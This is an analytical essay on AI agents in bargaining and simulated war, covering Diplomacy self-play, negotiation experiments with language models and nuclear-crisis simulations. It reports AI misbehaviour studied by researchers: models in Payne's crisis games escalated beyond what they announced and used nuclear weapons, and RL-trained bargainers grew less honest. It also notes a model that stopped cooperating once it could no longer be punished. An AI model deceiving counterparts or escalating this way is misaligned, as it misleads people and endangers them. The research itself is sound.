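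The value of n depends on what the enemy wants. The participants playing Russia thought Russia would use a pause to rebuild its army and keep its government secure. North Korea's rulers had their survival at stake almost from the start. Some players therefore wanted to keep attacking North Korea's ability to use its weapons while promising that the government could survive if it stopped. An opponent with a mirrored reward would not help test this idea, because it has no separate interest in surviving.

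Holding back has risks too. When the American side answered Russia's nuclear attack with conventional weapons alone, the players representing America's enemies saw this as weakness and took more risks in Asia. Some of the more exposed allies wanted to remove the North Korean and Russian threats permanently while they had the chance. Escalation sometimes worked and sometimes failed disastrously, and no course of action did consistently better than the others.

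These are experts' judgments about an invented war, so they are much weaker evidence than the studies of real wars. Before the workshop, participants had completed 106 games on their own as the United States, with AI playing the other countries. Half of them escalated at the first decision, but the AI adversaries rarely did. This may be weak evidence of how real adversaries behave, since the AI had learned mainly from material the organisers had prepared for the workshop.

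## How learning agents behave when interests partly coincide

Many of the mistakes described so far come from the reward, so the obvious fix is to reward each agent with its own side's payoff, including the costs of fighting. The agents could make and accept offers, and would learn by playing each other. But this does not determine which of the many possible settlements they will learn to expect, or whether an agent trained by A can reach a settlement with one trained by B.

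### Dividing $100

Two players each write down how much of $100 they want. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. A player who expects the other to demand $40 should demand $60, and a player who expects the other to demand $60 should demand $40. These two demands form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone. So does every other pair that adds up to $100, including $99 and $1. Two demands of $100 are also an equilibrium, because a player who asks for less still gets nothing if the other demands $100.

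Self-play could settle on any of these pairs, and chance early in training may decide which. Suppose one laboratory's training ends with the first player demanding $60 and the second $40, and another's ends with those demands reversed. Within each laboratory, the agents share the full $100 every time. But if the first player from one laboratory meets the second player from the other, they may both demand $60 and get nothing, or both demand $40 and leave $20 unclaimed.

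This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any minimax strategy for one side does equally well against any minimax strategy for the other, so the two laboratories would not need to find the same one. In the $100 game, a minimax strategy guarantees a player only $0, since the other player might demand everything.

The same problem can arise in war. In the limited campaign described earlier, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.50 and 0.70 to fighting. Suppose A's training produces agents that settle on 0.66 for A, and B's training produces agents that settle on 0.54 for A. When A's agent meets B's, A's demands 0.66 and B's demands 0.46, so they fight and get 0.50 and 0.30 on average. They fight even though both agents had the right payoffs and each had learned a settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

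People often agree because one option stands out. Schelling called such an option a focal point. For two strangers dividing $100, it is probably an even split. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that game theory alone does not predict which of several equilibria will occur, and that players need a similar sense of what stands out in order to reach the same one. An agent that starts from random play has no such sense unless training happens to produce it.

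An agent can also benefit from refusing to adapt. If Holmes and Moriarty both want to meet but prefer different stations, they are playing what game theorists call the battle of the sexes. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes simulations of this game in which one type of agent held to its preferred option even when that earned nothing. Two such agents never met, but against agents that were still learning, the stubborn agent always got its preferred option because the others adapted to it.

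### Diplomacy without human teachers

The board game Diplomacy is the main test of self-play among agents that need each other. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players reveal their orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they cannot exchange messages.

When a game of Diplomacy ends in a draw, a common scoring rule gives each player a share of the points proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. Researchers call Diplomacy zero-sum because the seven players' scores always add up to 100%. But any two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so the minimax guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

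Allies also have to agree on specific orders. A unit usually needs support from another to drive out a defender, and the support order must match the attack exactly. If two allies each attack and count on the other's support, both attacks may fail. It may not matter which of them attacks, as long as both expect the same one to.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so a neural network proposes a short list for each player. The program then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders, using a second network's forecasts of the final scores. It also tries small changes to the listed orders and adds those that do better. Both networks learn from the results during self-play.

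DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 87% over 26 games against top players of this version, or 78% after an adjustment for luck, which is superhuman. It was still some way from a true minimax strategy, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about nine games in ten.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%.

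| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot searches one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU also started from human games, then improved through self-play. DORA did well only among copies of DipNet, the weakest of the three. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA than DORA did among copies of SearchBot.

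The two training runs of DORA provide the clearest evidence. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet an agent from either run did badly among agents from the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run reached a different equilibrium. The agents may also have met positions unlike any they had trained on, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DORA beat unfamiliar opponents in the two-player game, which has the same map and almost the same rules, but no allies whose expectations it needed to share.

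### Staying close to human play

The next agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate recorded human games. In any position, this network gives each set of orders a the probability τ(a) that a human would choose it. If π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, the agent maximizes

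u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = sum over a of π(a) × ln[π(a)/τ(a)]

Here u(π) is the agent's expected score given how the others play. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the agent chooses exactly as humans do and grows as its choices differ more from theirs. λ sets how much weight D gets.

Suppose humans choose orders X nine times in ten and orders Y one time in ten, and Y brings an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the agent does best by choosing Y about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses Y about 94% of the time. If X and Y were equally good, it would choose them exactly as often as humans do at any λ. The penalty therefore helps with equilibrium selection, because the agent keeps to the human convention where several would work equally well and departs from it only where it has enough to gain.

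During a game, Diplodocus models each player with a λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own orders. It therefore models the others as playing roughly like humans, while choosing almost freely whatever works best against them. AlphaStar had a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore strategies, whereas the one in Diplodocus was meant to help it cooperate with human players.

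Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

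Elo ratings account for the strength of the other players, and the ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. BRBot had learned the best reply to the imitation network. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Starting from human games was not enough on its own. A version of DORA that started from them, but had no penalty for departing from human play, drifted away from it during training and scored about half as much as Diplodocus in games among a mixture of agents.

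Cicero, which Meta's researchers also presented in 2022, could negotiate in natural language, which Diplodocus could not. According to Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Cicero combined a language model with a planning module that proposed joint actions, and reached human level. Researchers have since begun to test general-purpose language models on Diplomacy with messages, using set-ups such as the one in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025).

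### When talk is worth learning

Bargaining is harder for agents that have to invent their own language. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which pairs of agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns without agreeing, both got nothing.

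Some pairs could see each other's proposals, which bound the sender if accepted. Some could also, or only, exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and committed nobody to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Pairs with neither channel had to accept or refuse proposals they could not see. Selfish agents got a reward for their own items, and prosocial agents got one for the total. The scores are shares of the highest joint reward possible:

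| | No channel | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents did not benefit from cheap talk and mostly repeated a single symbol. When they could see binding proposals, they learned to bargain, giving up items they valued less to get ones they valued more. Prosocial agents learned to use the symbols. One described its values, and the other worked out the best division. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, mentions similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other games.

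This fits the theory that messages convey more when interests are closer, but selfish agents might learn to communicate under other conditions. Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed to do so partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so misleading a partner had no consequences in later ones.

Rewarding both sides for their combined total would solve the problem only if both accepted that goal. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with ten partners, one of them prosocial. When the selfish agent went first and the two could see each other's proposals, it earned 81% of its maximum reward with the prosocial partner. When it could also tell its partners apart, it earned 96%.

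### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents may fail to agree even when both want to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied a lopsided version of the meeting game, in which two players choose between concerts of Bach and Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
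| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximizing the total payoff leads to Bach, which gives 5 against Stravinsky's 4. Maximizing the smaller payoff leads to Stravinsky, where it is 2 instead of 1. Maximizing the product of the payoffs means tossing a coin that both players can see, since the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. All three rules are impartial because none of them depends on which player is which.

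Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the agents still cooperated. That game has only one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided concert game, agents that had learned the same idea of fairness did slightly worse with strangers than with their training partners, while agents that had learned different ideas of fairness did much worse.

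In a more complex game about collecting coins, an agent sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner. The same mistake could be dangerous between states. In the limited campaign, for example, A's agent might aim to divide the savings from avoiding war equally, which gives A 0.60. B's agent might aim for the most equal division that A would accept, which gives A just over 0.50. If each mistakes the other's position for greed, they may fight, even though both would do better with any division between these two than with war.

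Stastny and colleagues then built agents that held several ideas of fairness and could switch if the partner seemed to be following another. The agents failed to agree only when they had no idea of fairness in common. But if one agent accepts either of two rules and the other accepts only one, they end up following the second agent's rule. A state that expected to face a flexible agent would therefore have a reason to build a rigid one. If both states built rigid agents with different rules, the agents would again fail to agree.

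### Bargaining by language models

DORA and Cao's selfish agents began with no conventions, whereas a large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many examples of splitting things evenly and haggling over prices. It can negotiate in words without special training, and it may already be able to predict well what people or other models will pick as the obvious choice.

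*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a study in which earlier language models could cooperate but did badly at the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages helped models in the prisoner's dilemma, but that GPT-4o coordinated less well in the battle of the sexes with messages than without them.

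Newer models do better, at least with copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was the same model and had them choose once, without messages. A pair scored 1 if it reached the best joint result and 0 if it only did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, that equilibrium has each player choose at random. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the equilibrium in nearly all of them but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in three, including the battle of the sexes.

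Some small models did much worse than random choice in games where two copies of a model had to choose different options, because the copies reasoned alike and picked the same one. Sinishaw and colleagues did not pair different models, so their experiment is also closer to DORA playing with copies of itself than to DORA playing with players that are not copies.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a study of 25 models in 38 games, including a version of the $100 game. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from about 32% to 51% of the money. At those averages, almost any two models would agree, and many pairs would leave money unclaimed. They would coordinate much better than agents that learn arbitrary conventions, but the pairings covered only 16 models, most of them smaller, and dividing money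 between equals has an unusually obvious focal point.

The models differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. A model's willingness to cooperate did not predict how much money it would demand, so cooperation in one kind of game is little guide to how a model will bargain.

Haggling over a price is closer to bargaining between states, because each side has a secret limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bought and sold groceries in up to six rounds of offers and messages. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, closed at least 97.5% of the deals without special training.

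When only one side knew both sides' limits, it usually got the smaller share of the gain, although theory predicts it should get the larger one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a seller who knew the buyer's limit kept only 29% of the gain. The informed side often made misleading claims about its own limit, but it still conceded towards the other side's ambitious offers.

The same researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's share of the gain from a deal, or zero if there was no deal. Like the repaired reward described at the start, this takes failure to agree into account. When only the buyer or only the seller was trained, that side got better prices and became less honest. One trained seller raised the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

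Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to bargain as both buyer and seller by playing against itself. After training, the outcomes favoured the seller. The model closed fewer deals than before and lost up to 14% of the available gain. Its messages stayed bland, but its offers went beyond what the other side could accept. The researchers tested only this model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models might learn to agree more often. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that self-play with a sensible mixed-motive reward can make bargaining worse.

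Training against a fixed opponent can have a different result. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained against a language-model seller that followed set rules. After a period of deadlock, the buyer learned to open with very low offers and then persuade the seller, and it closed most deals. This was presumably easier because the seller was not learning to resist.

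Bergemann and colleagues had a harder time balancing the share of the gain against the number of deals. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled the models' share but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the increase in share. They attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish walking away sensibly from accepting a bad deal. An agent bargaining for a state would need to make that distinction, because some offers are worse than fighting.

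A high opening price need not prevent agreement. Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. The most successful model opened with a high price and then conceded in measured steps. It got the largest share of the gain and reached agreement most often. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. However, the instructions to every model recommended bold openings and gradual concessions, so the results mostly show which models followed good advice well.

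In an earlier competition, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) collected instructions from 253 people and ran about 120,000 negotiations, all with GPT-4o-mini. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal. This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one above, because warmth here meant being friendly and understanding, and a negotiator can be friendly while conceding slowly.

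### From experiments to hostile states

Two hostile states would face the full problem of choosing among settlements, because their agents would learn separately and meet for the first time in a crisis, like agents from different runs of DORA. Diplomacy is a less exact model. Its players have a common interest because two of them can take territory from a third, whereas two states at war have a common interest because fighting harms them both. The total score in Diplomacy is fixed, so its seven players cannot all end up worse off.

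The solution that worked in Diplomacy is poorly suited to war. Diplodocus could imitate a large record of games played by the community it was about to join, but two hostile states have no such record. They may have fought each other once or never, and the 92 wars in Min's data are mostly between other countries, over other stakes and with other weapons. A could train an agent to stay close to how its own officers behave in wargames, but the enemy may not share their habits.

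Language models might provide a partial substitute, since two models trained on much the same human writing may agree that a river or an old border is the obvious place to stop. But Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that it was facing a copy of itself. A state would probably use its own model, keep it secret and have good reason to doubt anything the enemy revealed about its own.

The agents in Stastny and colleagues' fairness experiments also knew more than enemies do. They knew each other's rewards and had the same correct model of the world. States may disagree about who would win, and each has reasons to misrepresent how much it wants the prize. A could train many opponents separately, with different payoffs and different ideas of fairness, and check whether its agent can reach a settlement with each. This would show whether the agent can agree only with its own training partner,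 but not which of the opponents resembles B.

Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to an agent's future behaviour. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it. New versions changed too. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A state that had earned a reputation for restraint could lose it, or no longer deserve it, after a software update. (The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from games against fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing.)

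These agents also had much less at stake, except in simulated crises where researchers have put language models in charge of countries. A buyer and a seller who fail to agree on a bag of rice neither gain nor lose anything. If A and B fail to agree, each bears the costs of a war, and the stronger side may be able to take by force what the other refused to give up.

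## Giving an agent an objective other than victory

When researchers put language models in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises, the models often escalate. How far they go seems to depend partly on how the designers define success.

### A crisis scored by territory

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which language models led two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

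Each turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but each action also had a hidden number: 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. Territory was tracked as a single balance, so one side's gain was the other's loss. A lead of 5 points won the game immediately, and if time ran out first, the side that was ahead won. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but those losses did not directly change the territory balance.

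Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. He treated every action from 450 upwards as tactical use, although two of those actions are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulator's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

The models also used deception. Each announced what it intended to do before acting, but was free to do something else. For actions low on the list, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but for those in the middle it went further than announced 70% of the time. Threats seldom worked as coercion, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

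No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may think any concession would ruin their reputation.

The rules may provide a simpler explanation. One of the eight concessions was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire, but the game had no terms for the two sides to agree on. A model that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would lose territory and get nothing in return.

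Some of the briefings pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, Payne told the models that backing down would cost them their allies. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of a mineral deposit, with no partial victory. He notes that the code never states a country's ultimate goal, but the models could evidently identify what counted as winning. With a lead of 3.98 points, Claude wrote that it was "close to total victory".

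The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 tried to avoid nuclear use and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its most extreme actions rose from 175 to 900. Claude typically went as high as 850 in both kinds of game. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training on human ratings of its answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override that restraint. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

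### A change of goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, expected their AI players to escalate too. The players controlled two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. They wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first they also set their own aims. The states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

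That instruction changed how much Red wanted to win, but it also prevented Red from leaving the border where it was and gave it no reason to accept a compromise. If Red took the instruction literally, it would reject even a settlement that was much better for it than war.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They are cautious about this because they had only three cases, with a few runs of each. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players could freely choose both their aims and their moves, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. The contrast within their own study is somewhat cleaner because the players apparently wrote their own moves throughout, though a few runs can easily differ by chance.

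Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, propose instead that models learn to escalate from their training text. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. They express their doubts in private, so those doubts are mostly missing from the training text.

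Training text alone does not easily explain why League and Dawson's players avoided war until their instructions changed. But both explanations could be right. A model may learn from strategic writing how a leader determined to prevail behaves, and act that way only when the game gives it that goal.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the two. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary both who sets the goal and whether the moves come from a list. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. Repeating the runs would make the result more precise but would not remove any bias peculiar to that model, so other models would need testing too.

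A newer and much larger test leaves the question open because no version of its scenarios changed the state's goal. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. This share rose for three models when the researchers added sentences saying the state's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was possible.

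These rates look far lower than Payne's, but one answer is not comparable with a whole game. The model that most often recommended actual nuclear use did so in 1.9% of its answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes 32 choices for the two players. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 46%

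The length of the games could therefore explain much of Payne's 95%, but probably not all of it. Retaliation by the opponent may explain some of the rest. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had three models react to one another's moves and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could spiral towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

### The parts of a bargaining objective

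A designer who wants an agent that can bargain has to replace the single territory balance with a payoff for each side. Each payoff depends on the terms that a side ends up with and on its own losses:

u_A = v_A(terms) − losses_A

u_B = v_B(terms) − losses_B

Here v_A(terms) is how much A values an outcome, and it must be defined for every possible settlement as well as for victory and defeat. The two sides' payoffs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so each side's payoff for joint ruin can be as low as its government judges it to be. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, similarly want AI in wargames to account for the possibility that escalation leads to a catastrophe with no winner, while allowing that some conflicts do have winners and losers.

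Changing only A's reward isn't enough. If the simulated opponent still gets a reward for beating A, it will turn down A's offers or use them to gain time. A's agent will then learn that making offers is pointless.

A also doesn't know B's real payoffs. The agent needs a probability for each kind of adversary that B might be, and it should maximize its average payoff across them:

sum over kinds k of P(k) × (A's expected payoff if B is of kind k)

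For example, suppose A is winning a war against a nuclear-armed B. As in the earlier calculation, victory is worth 1 to A, a lasting settlement is worth 0.6 and nuclear war is worth −20. B may be fearful, meaning it is fighting to keep its government in power. A fearful B would keep to a settlement, but there is a 5% chance that it would use nuclear weapons if A pressed on. Or B may be greedy, meaning it is fighting for land. A greedy B would be less likely to risk its own destruction, so the chance of nuclear war if A pressed on is only 0.5%. But it would use a settlement to rearm and attack again, so settling would be worth only 0.1 to A.

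| A's choice | B is fearful | B is greedy | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 | 0.995 − 0.005 × 20 ≈ 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Settle now | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A should press on if it thinks B is more than about 45% likely to be greedy, and settle otherwise. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning would press on either way, because it would have a 95% chance of winning against a fearful B and a 99.5% chance against a greedy one.

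Being able to make offers improves A's position. Suppose A offers to leave B's government alone if B first withdraws from the land it holds. A fearful B accepts, because it cares more about survival than land. A greedy B refuses, because it would be giving up what it is fighting for, and A keeps fighting. A's average payoff is then (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75, minus the loss from the delay. The offer is valuable here partly because A learns what B wants from its answer.

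This works only if a fearful B believes that A will leave it alone after B withdraws. The simulator therefore needs actions that make assurances more believable, such as letting in inspectors or exchanging concessions in stages. It also needs opponents that remember broken promises. Payne's models received a record of how closely the opponent's recent actions had matched its announcements, and large deceptions stayed on that record for longer. But the models had no agreements to keep or break.

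Even with all these parts, two agents that had trained separately might still expect different settlements and fail to agree.

### Ivans and Sams

Researchers tried some of this long before agents learned by self-play. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US military, built a computer simulation of war between the superpowers. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes the part that made decisions for the national leaders. Because specialists disagreed about how the leaders would behave, the researchers planned several versions of each leadership, calling the Soviet ones "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams".

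The Ivans and Sams each followed many if-then rules and didn't learn. The rules were written in a programming language close enough to English for analysts to read and change. The team began each agent with a short essay on the leader's outlook and a checklist covering traits such as taste for risk and how easily the leader changed objectives.

Ivan K, for example, was an opportunist who strongly wanted to avoid nuclear war. If he conquered Iran, he would try to take more of the Persian Gulf region, but he might settle for northern Iran, at least for a time, to avoid a direct fight with the United States. Sam 5 regarded nuclear weapons as a way to show resolve, but he considered his strategy a failure if a demonstrative strike led to general tactical nuclear war. The two leaders therefore had different aims but wanted to avoid some of the same outcomes.

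At each decision, the program assessed the situation and updated its assumptions about the opponent. It then decided how far to escalate, what to aim for and which war plan to use. Before carrying out the plan, it ran a test in a game within the game, using its own picture of the opponent. This picture could be wrong, so a Sam might mistake a cautious Ivan for a gambler. If the plan failed the test, the program looked for another strategy and then, if necessary, considered other objectives.

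Davis and colleagues illustrated the reasoning they wanted with an imagined leader summing up a long meeting. He has achieved his main objectives but not all he had hoped for. Further progress looks marginal and the risks look big, so he decides to consolidate his gains and wind down the war, a decision that a win-maximizing agent could not reach.

The leaders in RAND's system chose from ready-made war plans and did not compose offers, so the system was not a complete model of bargaining. They followed rules for particular situations instead of maximizing a payoff. Davis and colleagues chose this approach because they thought that even a thoughtful leader finds it easier to decide particular cases than to state general principles for resolving conflicts between goals. The rules meant they did not have to assign a value to every outcome, but hundreds of separate rules may imply inconsistent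 values without anyone noticing.

They also had little to check the rules against, since the superpowers had been through very few crises and no war. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader, while others found him very realistic. The work may still have been useful for finding out what people really believed. Davis (1989) reports in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* that the rigour the work required could change basic views about escalation and de-escalation.

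Designers could train an agent against a modern set of Ivans with many different goals, unlike the opponents in AlphaStar's league, which varied in style of play but shared one goal. League and Dawson point out that designers can specify a player's background in the prompt, so language models could play the Ivans from short descriptions. The agent would still be unprepared for an adversary whose goals nobody had thought of.

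### Who sets the payoffs

RAND's team avoided putting numbers on the leaders' goals, but a learning agent needs such numbers. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that machines can't supply them. In their account, a decision has several parts, including prediction (filling in missing information) and judgment (specifying payoffs). Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

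In war, judgment includes the objectives of a mission and the limits on how soldiers may pursue them. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard these as questions of political preference and moral value, on which AI is of little help. They expect automation to work best where data is plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Strategy and command usually lack both. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), makes a similar case and warns that both good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) agrees that AI cannot be relied on for judgment.

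If they are right, A cannot learn from training that a settlement is worth 0.6 and nuclear war −20. A's leaders have to set these values, and they may disagree. But scoring a victory as +1 and a defeat as −1 is also a judgment, that nothing else matters, and a designer who copies this score from Go makes that judgment for the government, perhaps without realizing it. The objection is a good reason for political leaders to set the payoffs, but not a reason to keep the ones from Go.

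The leaders may not have to agree on exact numbers either. With the fearful B, if nuclear war is worth −R to A, pressing on is worth 0.95 − 0.05R. When R is above 7, that is less than the 0.6 A gets from settling. A minister who thinks R is 20 and one who thinks it is 200 should therefore both settle. An analyst could show the ministers this threshold instead of asking them for a number. This helps less if some ministers put R at 5 and others at 10. The threshold also depends on the 5% chance of nuclear war, which is a guess.

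Some judgments are better expressed as prohibitions than as penalties. If an agent only loses points for killing civilians, it will kill them whenever the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Designers can instead remove an action from the agent's options, as the German group did with departures from its operational plan.

A language model can say what it would prefer, but its preferences may not be a sound basis for this judgment. Payne's models showed preferences that were not those of any government, such as GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. A model's answers may also be unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions.

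### Aims that change during a war

Payoffs that match a government's aims at the start of a war may not match them later. In the Korean War, the American aim expanded from defending South Korea to unifying Korea, then narrowed again after China intervened.

Some changes in aims don't require new payoffs. The terms A should accept depend on its chance of winning, so an agent that maximizes A's payoff would demand more after a success and less after a setback.

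At other times, leaders really do come to value something differently, perhaps after heavy casualties or a change of government. An agent with fixed payoffs would keep pursuing the old aims. RAND's analysts could change an objective by rewriting a rule, but Goodman and colleagues doubt that an agent could switch to an objective on which it had not trained. Designers could address this doubt by making the payoffs an input, like the position on the map, and training the agent on many different sets of them.

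However, payoffs that are easy to change make assurances harder to believe. A may sincerely want only a border district today, but B knows that A's leaders can give the agent a larger aim tomorrow, especially if B's concession has made that aim easier to achieve. To solve this problem, A's government has to limit its own freedom, for example by withdrawing troops or accepting inspectors. Training the agent better won't solve it.

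### A known willingness to settle

An adversary may exploit an agent known to prefer settling. In games without a deadline, for example, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents rated its resolve highly credible about half the time. Payne concludes that they believed it and escalated because they expected it to hold back.

A bargaining agent could have a similar problem. In the limited campaign from the earlier examples, B would concede up to 0.70 to avoid a war. But if B can make a final offer and knows that A will accept anything above 0.50, it will offer about 0.51. A's government could therefore order its agent to refuse anything below 0.60, and make sure that B knows this. If B is free to respond, it concedes 0.60, and A gets 0.09 more than it would have without the order. If B has already committed itself to conceding no more than 0.55, they fight and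 A gets 0.50, only 0.01 less than the offer it would otherwise have accepted.

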